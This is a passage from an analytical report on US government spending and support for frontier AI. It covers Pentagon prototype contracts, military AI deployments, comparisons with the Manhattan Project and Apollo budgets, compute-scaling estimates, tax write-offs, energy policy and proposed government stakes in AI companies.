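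The Pentagon's schedule for getting new models also shows that it is a customer. Under a Pentagon memorandum on AI, which LexBlog summarized, the department would receive the latest versions within 30 days of their public release. That is very fast for military software, but the public would still get each model first.

### The ceilings beside company revenue

The four ceilings total $800 million. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of that year, or roughly $109 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the total of all four ceilings in a little over a week, its own $200 million ceiling in less than two days, and the $2 million that the Pentagon obligated in under half an hour. Its adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, and the full $200 million would have covered less than 2 percent of it.

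This comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon, because OpenAI was much smaller when it signed. In June 2025 it reported revenue of $10 billion a year. The contract's ceiling, spread over two years, would have added about 1 percent to that, which is respectable for one customer but too little to affect the pace of development. By late 2026 the company was earning as much in a quarter as it had expected in mid-2025 to earn in a year.

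The Pentagon's contract lists for the same two days include some much less glamorous purchases.

| Contract | Ceiling | Ceiling per year of its term | Obligated at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI prototype** | $200 million | $100 million | $2.0 million |
| **All four AI prototypes** | $800 million | $400 million | $8.0 million |
| **Maintenance at Tinker Air Force Base, Oklahoma** | $464 million | About $77 million | $15,000 |
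| **New avionics for T-6A training aircraft** | $2.18 billion | About $255 million | $8.8 million |

The avionics contract, for cockpit electronics in a training plane for new pilots, has a ceiling almost three times that of the four AI agreements combined. But it runs until January 2034, so the AI agreements have the higher ceiling per year. Low obligations at signing, such as the $15,000 for Tinker, are also common because the Pentagon adds money as it places orders. The $2 million that each AI company received at first is therefore weak evidence of how much the Pentagon would spend. Stronger evidence is that it had apparently added nothing to OpenAI's agreement by the following March.

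Palantir is an example of what the Pentagon pays when it adopts software on a large scale. The Defense Department has paid the company at least $1.4 billion since 2008, counting actual payments rather than contract ceilings, according to a Brennan Center analysis cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Palantir's defense revenue has grown by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade. The Pentagon has also made Maven, Palantir's system for battlefield awareness and target recognition, a "program of record", which gives it continuing long-term funding. None of the 2025 prototype agreements is publicly known to have reached that status.

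The Bulletin also found that nine AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for work with the Pentagon in the last fiscal year, less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. It chose firms that had recently received CDAO awards or owned a large stake in a company that had, so the total covers a wider group than the companies that build frontier models.

### Agreements since 2025

Later purchases put the models into much wider use, but few have a public price. An exception is an October 2025 agreement in which US Cyber Command bought training on OpenAI's platform for $3.5 million, all of it obligated at once, according to HigherGov. On the public record, the Pentagon committed more money to training one command to use OpenAI's products than to OpenAI's prototype for the entire department.

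The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a secure website that the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would follow (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but ChatGPT and xAI's Grok only became available to staff on August 31. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the models there may handle sensitive but not classified data. ChatGPT is intended for work such as planning, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with the work gave travel forms as an example.

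Graham (2026) reported in September that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, and Harper (2026) reported that it attracts about half a million "power users", the most active group. Graham also reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer had rejected calls to slow AI development, because "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He used the language of arms control for a technology that the department had just made available for filling out forms.

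The service is still behind what the public can buy. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. Access may vary, since a Pentagon team had taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents that July. Agents were the stated purpose of the 2025 awards, which were made more than a year before the official described these limits.

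Work on classified networks is closer to combat. OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, 2026, provided for its engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the commands that run operations abroad. According to DW, the Pentagon signed agreements for classified networks in May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and quotes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The companies and the Pentagon have released few details, so these agreements could be worth far more than the 2025 awards.

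Civilian agencies got similar products for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered them a year of ChatGPT for $1 per agency. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has since arranged discounted prices based on how much each agency uses, and it expects them to last more than two years. OpenAI says that over a million government employees already have access and that the new arrangement makes about 23 million public sector workers eligible.

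Software companies often charge almost nothing for the first year and then bill for use. Here, that meant the company was subsidizing the government, the reverse of how industrial policy usually works.

### Dependence at a low price

Some observers think these sums badly understate how much the military relies on the companies. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the contracts show the companies to be much more closely integrated into Pentagon AI development than people had realized. A frontier model is cheap for the Pentagon because investors and millions of other customers pay for its development, so its price doesn't measure what the military would lose without it.

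Claude is the best evidence for this view. National security agencies used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". When the Pentagon banned Claude in its dispute with Anthropic, commanders couldn't stop using it immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in bombing Iran despite the ban, including to identify targets, as The Intercept noted.

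A customer may also depend on a supplier for knowledge. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor proprietary AI systems properly. If only the company can explain why a model made a mistake, an officer has to trust the company's explanation, even if the contract is small.

This argument is right that AI is important to the military, so the small contracts don't prove that the military considers it a minor convenience. But the dependence on Anthropic was fairly short-lived. By September 10, about six months after the ban, Michael estimated that 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He also claimed that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had an incentive to make the change sound easy. But if the move was mostly complete, competing models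 were close enough to Claude for the Pentagon to replace its only supplier within months.

The military may now depend less on any one company but more on frontier models in general. Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers, since the lead changes "every month" and perhaps every week. Armies likewise prefer to have several suppliers of fuel and ammunition, which they can't fight without.

The contracts therefore fit the procurement reading best. The Pentagon pays for access and help, the companies keep ownership of their models and sell them to other customers, and a supplier that refused the terms lost its place to competitors. The industrial policy reading has little support because the known payments are too small to help companies of this size, although a Pentagon award may help them win other government customers. The risk forecasts and embedded engineers are compatible with the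 looser superweapon reading, but large buyers of business software often ask for a supplier's future plans and on-site engineers too.

Any of these prototypes could lead to a production deal worth billions without another competition. Even that deal would look like the purchase of an important commercial product, as with Palantir, unless the Pentagon also demanded the model's weights, exclusive use or a say over who else could buy it.

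## Public spending beside private investment and past crash programs

The Pentagon's four prototype agreements, worth up to $800 million in total, are a small part of federal AI spending. Whether the government is running a crash program depends on how its total AI spending compares with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which officials keep invoking.

### What the bomb and the moon landings cost

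In 2009, when some lawmakers wanted a crash program for energy, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared the costs of the first two with federal spending on energy research after the 1973 oil embargo.

| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Peak share of national output | Peak share of federal spending |
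|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | $22 billion | 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| **Apollo** | $98 billion | 14 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| **Energy technology research** | $118 billion | 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $33 billion in today's prices, less than the largest technology companies together now invest in a month. But the American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, so the share of national output is a better measure of what the country gave up. The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share at their peaks. Apollo took a larger share of the federal budget only because the wartime budget was so large.

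The bomb also cost far more than its managers first expected. They estimated about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by 1946 they had spent $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Congressional leaders kept approving the money without knowing what it was for. To keep paying after such an overrun, the government must have wanted the bomb badly.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that 0.4 percent of US output was about $122 billion a year, which implies an economy of $30.5 trillion. The economy has grown since mid-2025, and each additional trillion dollars of output raises the 0.4 percent figure by $4 billion, so $122 billion is slightly too low for late 2026.

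### Research budgets

The most recent government-wide count of AI research funding is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, put the president's fiscal 2026 request at $2.8 billion. Of that, $1.83 billion was for programs mainly about AI, and the rest was for the AI portion of other work, such as cybersecurity or supercomputing.

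Civilian agencies accounted for about $1.25 billion of the $1.83 billion. The Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, accounted for the other $582 million. The civilian figure includes $82 million for the agency that maintains nuclear warheads. The National Science Foundation had the largest single share, $412 million, and many of its grants go to university scientists who publish their results.

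The administration's request was 22 percent below the council's 2025 estimate of $2.36 billion for the same core category. The National Science Foundation's part would have fallen by a quarter. Trump's budget office sent the request to Congress in May 2025, two months before the White House promised "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in AI. An official could reply that companies were already paying for AI research, and the council does say that federal research "intentionally complements industry investments". That is a sensible reason to spend less, but a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to act on it.

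The 2026 figures are requests, and Congress rejected some of the cuts. It gave the National Science Foundation about $8.8 billion for 2026, so actual spending on AI research that year was probably closer to the 2025 level. The difference is a few hundred million dollars.

The clearest increase in civilian AI money for 2027 would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave the institute $56 million for AI work in 2026, and the administration asked for $73 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Nearly all of the increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Its budget would more than double, from about $11 million to $27 million. The request would also pay for 34 new AI staff. The center is the office best placed to tell the government how capable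 the models are, but its budget would still be tiny.

The Energy Department's $1.2 billion request for AI supercomputers was much larger, but both chambers declined to fund it as proposed. Adding the $8 billion or more announced for the Genesis Mission would double-count some of the research budgets above. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said in April 2026 that Genesis needed "a lot more" money but that it was hard to define exactly how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026).

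### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a request for $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* defines this as computers the government owns and controls outright, rather than capacity rented from cloud companies. The request includes $4.2 billion for buying equipment, a budget line that had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

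The Pentagon also requested two smaller sums: $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects that would apply AI to cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. Together with the infrastructure, these bring the request for general-purpose AI to $48.9 billion, a little over 3 percent of the Pentagon's total request. The department requested almost exactly the same amount for critical minerals.

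Even so, $46 billion is more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's prices. The planned spending is also the strongest evidence in the federal budget for the superweapon reading, because the state would own the machines. Officials say they want to build one system that several agencies can share, instead of buying separate clusters of chips as each need arises. The plan includes a "strategic training core", and a government would need something like that to train its own frontier model.

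Other parts of the plan suggest that the Pentagon mostly wants to run models rather than train them. It would put regional computing centers beside the military's commands and pack smaller computers into containers for use in the field. Computers spread out this way can answer many soldiers' questions quickly but are poorly suited to training one enormous model together. Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and operate.

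DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal initiative" to build hardened data centers for highly classified work and fill them with chips. The budget documents describe both this initiative and the $46 billion as a replacement for scattered clusters, so the smaller sum is probably part of the larger one. DefenseScoop links the request to the Pentagon's rush to use commercial models for planning battles, detecting threats and managing supplies. A Pentagon official told the publication that the new machines would support AI throughout the federal government. By this account, the department would own its data centers for security and cost reasons but still get its models from companies.

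None of this money is in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. The department requested $350 billion of its 2027 budget through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed AI, drones and the Golden Dome missile defense system among the department's priorities for reconciliation money. Nearly all the Golden Dome money was in the same package, so putting the AI money there doesn't show that officials cared less about AI.

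The $350 billion Trump wanted for the military became much harder to get. In July 2026 House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan with $60 billion for defense, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. The Senate didn't vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). On November 12 Trump urged Republican senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill that size was "not going to happen", and that any smaller one would have to cover costs from Venezuela and Iran.

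Senate appropriators rescued part of the reconciliation request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular Pentagon bill, with priority for Golden Dome, drones and munitions, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). AI data centers were not among those priorities, though the bill may include some money for them. The appropriators could fund only about a fifth of the president's list, and they evidently thought first of weapons used up in a war with Iran.

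### Drones and autonomous weapons

A headline total for "AI and autonomy" would include the Pentagon's drones, which cost more than its data centers. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones, received $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, about 24,000 percent more, with only $1 billion of it in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

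The remaining $53.6 billion is for "drone dominance". About $16.9 billion would buy air, land and sea drones, and $14.4 billion would pay for defenses against enemy drones at more than 250 sites. Another $13.5 billion would go to supply networks, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms. The spending closest to AI research is $4.5 billion, or 8 percent of the drone money, for the software and controls that let drones work together.

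The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as a drone that refuels Navy aircraft. People steer some of these systems by radio, so those may contain very little AI. The spending reflects what the Pentagon learned from recent wars about cheap flying weapons, and would make sense even if the Pentagon had no interest in AGI.

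### Working out the ratio

Federal AI spending as a percentage of the $122 billion depends on what counts as AI spending. The table uses the 2026 research request throughout because research spending is so small compared with the Pentagon's figures.

| What the count includes | Sum per year | Share of $122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Core AI research at civilian agencies** | $1.25 billion | 1% |
| **All federal AI research, including the Pentagon's** | $2.8 billion | 2% |
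| **The same, plus the Pentagon's $48.9 billion spread over five years** | $12.6 billion | 10% |
| **The same, with the $48.9 billion spent in one year** | $51.7 billion | 42% |
| **Research, AI and command systems, drones and other autonomous systems, all in one year** | $135.5 billion | 111% |

The third row is more realistic than the fourth because MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as paying for a multi-year effort, and nobody can build secure data centers at several sites in twelve months. The five-year period is only an assumption, but spreading the money over three years would still give a share of just 16 percent.

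The last row uses MeriTalk's total of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which includes the $46 billion, Maven, and systems that help units share targets. On this broadest count, the administration asked for as much as the Manhattan Project took at its peak. But more than half of that sum is for drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems, and the drone money is meant to last several years.

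Only the first two rows resemble what the government has been spending. Congress provided further money for 2026 in the budget law of July 2025, which included $15 billion to bring low-cost weapons into production. Janes reported that this covered AI along with drones, factories and other technologies. If all $15 billion counted as AI spending in a single year, the total for 2026 would be about $18 billion, or 15 percent of the target. The law's actual contribution is certainly smaller. The Pentagon's ordinary budget also pays for AI inside many weapons and software programs, which would raise the total a little.

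The gap is smaller between federal AI research and the 1970s energy program, which sought alternatives to imported oil and which most people regard as less successful than the other two. That program's spending peaked at 0.1 percent of output, equivalent to about $30 billion today, and federal AI research spending is 9 percent of that amount.

### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets, which for the largest technology firms now means mostly data centers and chips. In their January and February 2026 results, Amazon forecast capital expenditure of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $150 billion.

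The four companies' total is about $655 billion, using the midpoints of the ranges. That is about 2 percent of US economic output, more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. At this rate, the companies spend as much as the whole federal AI research request in about a day and a half, and the Pentagon's $46 billion in less than four weeks.

The $655 billion includes spending on data centers abroad and on Amazon's warehouses. It is also based on forecasts from the start of the year, which companies revise every quarter. Even if only half of it went to AI in the United States, private companies would still be spending well over twice the Manhattan Project's share.

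Measured by cost, the United States therefore has an AI crash program, and private investors are paying for it. This matches the industrial policy and procurement readings and contradicts the strict superweapon reading.

### Who owns the computing power

Budgets can understate the government's effort if it gets more from each dollar than companies do or already owns what it needs. Computing power is a more direct measure, because nobody can train a frontier model without a very large number of specialized chips.

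The US government used to compare well with private companies in AI computing power. Epoch AI's 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers worldwide found that companies' share of the computing power in its data rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent by early 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The data cover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the change is too large to be explained by which machines the study included.

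The largest individual machines show the same change. El Capitan, which the Energy Department uses to simulate nuclear weapons, was the most powerful public AI supercomputer in the study. It had about 22 percent of the AI performance of Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster in Memphis that Elon Musk's startup xAI built and used to train a chatbot.

The government is buying bigger computers. A Department of Energy timeline lists Lux, in partnership with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business. Discovery at Oak Ridge and Doudna at Berkeley will follow. When the department announced the Nvidia machines in October 2025, it planned to use 10,000 of the company's Blackwell chips in Equinox and 100,000 in Solstice.

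Since each Blackwell chip does about twice the work of a chip in the original Colossus, Solstice should be slightly more powerful than Colossus was in early 2025, which would be a huge improvement for government scientists. But private developers are also building, and Berg and Ho assumed that one site in Abilene, Texas, would eventually use 3.4 gigawatts, more than ten times what Colossus needed in early 2025. They warned that the plans for such sites were changing.

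The Energy Department also depends on the industry for these machines, through what it calls "novel public-private partnerships" in which companies help provide computers that government scientists will use. Unlike in the Manhattan Project, the government is asking the companies that own most of the computing power to help it get more.

### What a national project could train

Berg and Ho tried to estimate how large a model the government could train if it started a Manhattan Project for AI, though they didn't predict or recommend one. Their hypothetical project would combine private companies' computing power and spend a share of national output similar to what the Manhattan Project or Apollo spent at its peak.

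Berg and Ho measured the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶. Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 and 500 times as much as Grok 3.

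They reached their estimate in two ways. For the first, they assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with four fifths spent on hardware, and a 30 percent annual improvement in chips' performance per dollar. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles their output, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

In the second method, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's chip sales and assumed that the national project would take over nearly all the AI hardware in the country. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. These could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The published estimate lies between the results of the two methods.

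The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this much power because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power in 2027, and federal law would let the project get equipment before other buyers, a priority similar to the Manhattan Project's. They estimated that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips.

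The $244 billion figure is based on a generous estimate of Apollo's spending. Berg and Ho used 0.8 percent of output, their figure for all of NASA at its peak, while the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4 percent. Using the smaller share would halve the result of the first route to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is still nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Berg and Ho named more serious problems themselves. Researchers usually scale up in stages, with trial runs to find out what breaks, and jumping from today's models to a model hundreds of times larger could waste a huge amount of money. A national project might also begin because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, in which case Nvidia couldn't deliver them. A government trying to buy every chip at once would also drive up the price.

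By December 2026, the government had neither started such a project nor combined the companies' computers, so meeting the 2027 deadline has become very unlikely. Money is no longer the obstacle, since the four largest investors' planned spending for 2026 is more than twice the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed for their hypothetical project. The government could still contribute by putting the country's AI chips under one organization, which Berg and Ho estimated would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, even without extra electricity, and bring larger models forward by about a year.

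Consolidation would take less public money than building everything again, but the government would have to force competitors to hand over their most valuable equipment. An administration that believed the first country to build AGI would win a decisive advantage, and that China was close behind, would have a strong reason to consider consolidation. The 2027 budget request would fund new government machines and let the companies keep their chips.

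If Congress had granted the Pentagon's $46 billion request and the Pentagon had spent it all on one cluster at mid-2025 prices, then by the same arithmetic it could have trained a model with about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, roughly 14 times as many as Grok 3. That would have put the government among the developers of frontier models, at least by the standards of 2025. The Pentagon would also have needed researchers who know how to train such a model, and nearly all of them work for the companies.

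### How far the objections change the result

Public spending may be a poor measure of what the government believes when private firms are already paying. No investor would have built an atomic bomb in 1942, because it had one possible customer and no price. The Congressional Research Service argued similarly in 2009 that the government was the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, while private buyers would decide whether a new energy technology succeeded. AI is much closer to energy, since companies sell it to more than a billion people.

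This objection leaves the ratio at 2 percent but greatly reduces what it shows. Another $122 billion a year would have increased the four companies' combined spending by less than a fifth, so even an official who fully believed in a superweapon might decide that the increase wasn't worth the money. Low spending is therefore strong evidence against a state-run program but very little evidence against the looser superweapon reading. The government's treatment of the companies' models, chips and exports is a better test of that reading. The ratio also leaves out tax relief.

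Classified spending could change the ratio. Each year the government publishes its total intelligence spending but not what the money buys. For fiscal 2024 the total was $106.3 billion, of which $76.5 billion went to national programs and $29.8 billion to military ones. Even if the agencies had spent all of it on AI, that would have been less than $122 billion. If they spent a tenth of it on AI, the federal share would rise by about 9 percentage points.

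The published intelligence budget doesn't cover all secret spending, because the Pentagon also has secret weapons programs outside it. The Pentagon's overall totals usually still include those programs, as they do the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence. A hidden program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need more than $100 billion a year and millions of chips. A program a tenth that size would be much easier to hide and could still matter a great deal.

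The choice of yardstick changes the comparison moderately. The federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year, so the Manhattan Project's 1 percent share of federal spending would be about $70 billion today, and Apollo's 2.2 percent would be about $154 billion. Federal AI research equals 4 percent of the Manhattan Project figure and 2 percent of the Apollo figure. Measured against the $70 billion, the one-year version of the Pentagon's request for general-purpose AI would be 74 percent instead of 42.

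Definitions change the result far more than secrecy or the choice of yardstick does, since the government's total can be 1 percent or 111 percent of the target depending on what is counted. Most of the gap comes from drones and from money that Congress hasn't granted. People can argue that Washington already has an AI Manhattan Project by citing the Pentagon's request and including every remotely piloted aircraft, or that it is neglecting AI by citing the research budget alone. The $46 billion is the most informative figure for AGI, because it is the only large sum that would have bought the government computers able to train a general-purpose model. In late November 2026 the president was still asking for it, and the chairman of the House committee that oversees the Pentagon had said that the bill containing it would not pass.

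## Help for private builders: land, power, tax relief and exports

Much of the federal help for AI companies falls outside research budgets and contracts. Officials can lease a company land, speed up its permits, lend money to its power supplier, defer its taxes or open a foreign market to it. None of this is a purchase, so the procurement reading can't explain it.

### Federal land and faster permits

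Biden started the policy of offering federal land. Six days before he left office in January 2025, he ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find sites that companies could lease for AI data centers if they also supplied new clean power. Trump revoked the order that July and issued one without the clean power condition.

Trump's order applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and to the power lines, turbines and other equipment that serve them. Federal law requires an environmental review when an agency funds, permits or leases land to a major project, and a full review can take years. The order directs agencies to exempt more kinds of projects and to presume that no review is needed if federal aid covers less than half the cost.

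Delays are expensive for these companies because chips lose value quickly. If $10 billion worth of chips last five years, they lose about $170 million in value each month they sit idle for lack of a building or a power line. But most data centers stand on private land, where counties decide on zoning and state regulators oversee the utilities. Faster federal permitting helps only projects that need a federal permit, such as those that would fill in a wetland.

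In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The government owned the plants at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Under the new plan, private developers would pay for, own and run the data centers, while the government would keep the land.

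### Loans and orders for electricity

In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years to match what its data centers use. If the loan's interest rate is two percentage points lower than a private lender's, Constellation saves about $20 million a year. Constellation had announced the restart more than a year before it got the loan, so the loan probably mainly made a planned project cheaper.

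The department has also used emergency powers to keep old power plants open. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to retire, it ordered the plant to keep running, and it has renewed such orders every 90 days. The plant's owner reported a net cost of $29 million for the first five weeks, which electricity customers across the region have to cover. AI companies benefit from the extra supply, as does everyone else on the grid, but the coal industry benefits most directly.

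The most valuable help with power may be a rule change. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked federal electricity regulators to standardize how large users connect to transmission lines, and to speed up connections for those that bring their own generation or agree to cut their use when supplies are short. A data center facing a wait of years would gain far more from a faster connection than from cheap credit, and the rule change would cost the Treasury almost nothing.

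### Writing off chips and research

The budget law of July 2025 contains the largest federal benefit for AI builders, though it doesn't single them out. Companies can now deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. They can also deduct domestic research costs, including programmers' salaries, all at once instead of over five years as before. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that, across all industries, the equipment rule would reduce federal revenue by about $363 billion over ten years and the research rule by about $141 billion.

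Suppose a company buys $10 billion worth of servers. On the ordinary schedule, it deducts 20 percent of the cost in the first year, which saves it $420 million at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. With the full write-off, it saves $2.1 billion that year but has nothing left to deduct later. The total saving is the same either way, so the company in effect gets an interest-free loan of nearly $1.7 billion that it repays over the next five years. If it would otherwise borrow at 7 percent, the loan is worth about $230 million, or 2.3 percent of the price of the servers.

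Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were on course to invest about $655 billion in 2026. If $300 billion of that went to qualifying American equipment, the write-off would postpone about $50 billion in taxes in the first year and have a lasting value of about $7 billion, two and a half times the federal request for AI research. The gain over previous law is somewhat smaller, because that law already allowed a partial write-off, which was due to expire in 2027.

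Meta told investors in October 2025 that it expected to pay significantly less federal tax that year and in later years, but it didn't say how much less. In the same quarter it recorded an accounting charge of nearly $16 billion, because a separate minimum tax on very large companies will limit its use of some tax benefits.

A company needs taxable profits to benefit from the write-off right away. OpenAI loses billions of dollars every quarter, so it benefits mostly indirectly, if the cloud companies that rent it computers pass on some of their savings. The write-off therefore favors large, established technology companies over the startups that build some of the most capable models.

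Chip factories get much more generous treatment. The same law raised a tax credit for building and equipping them from 25 to 35 percent. A company that spends $10 billion on a factory can permanently cut its tax bill by $3.5 billion, about 15 times what the write-off is worth on $10 billion of servers. In late October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to support extending this credit to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment.

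### The exchange over a federal backstop

Nine days after that request, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that the government would repay lenders if OpenAI couldn't. Lenders charge less interest on guaranteed debt. If a guarantee cut the rate on $100 billion of debt from 9 to 6 percent, OpenAI would save $3 billion a year, and the government would pay nothing unless the company defaulted.

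Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours and wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking one. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

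Sacks's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the superweapon reading, since a government that thought one of these companies was close to a decisive weapon would worry about its bankruptcy. But he clearly ruled out only the rescue of a failed company, which is a different policy from guaranteeing a healthy company's loans. In the same post he promised to make permitting and power generation easier, and Trump's data center order had already directed the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support large projects financially, with loan guarantees as one option.

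Later that month Sacks cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. He didn't take back his refusal, but lenders know that an official with those views will find it hard to refuse help if a very large borrower gets into trouble.

### Government shares in companies

Trump's administration has been more willing to take stakes in companies than any other in decades. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The Energy Department later took small stakes in a lithium developer and its Nevada mine. Chips and data centers need some of these minerals, but so do cars, missiles and wind turbines.

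The largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government received 9.9 percent of the company, plus warrants to buy more, in return for $8.9 billion, most of which had been meant as grants. Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also include advice that "rejection will have consequences" and mention the help a friendly administration could give, including with customers. These papers are Intel's account of the conversation, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at the company's request.

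The industrial policy reading predicts that a state will threaten to withhold favors when a company resists. The bargaining was rough, but the government took a minority share without a seat on the board. Officials knew how to write a veto into a deal when they wanted one. In 2025, the government got more control over U.S. Steel through a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

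The US government has announced no stake in any company whose main business is building frontier models, though Trump has repeatedly raised the idea. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to go further.

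In July, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). By October Trump was still noncommittal, telling *TIME*, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

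The president has shown interest in a stake, and one company has offered him one. A 5 percent share would let the public profit from OpenAI's growth but wouldn't let officials decide what it builds or who may use it. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company that it regulates and buys from, a conflict that Abdullahi raised. And it would reopen the question Sacks had tried to close, because the government would lose money if OpenAI failed.

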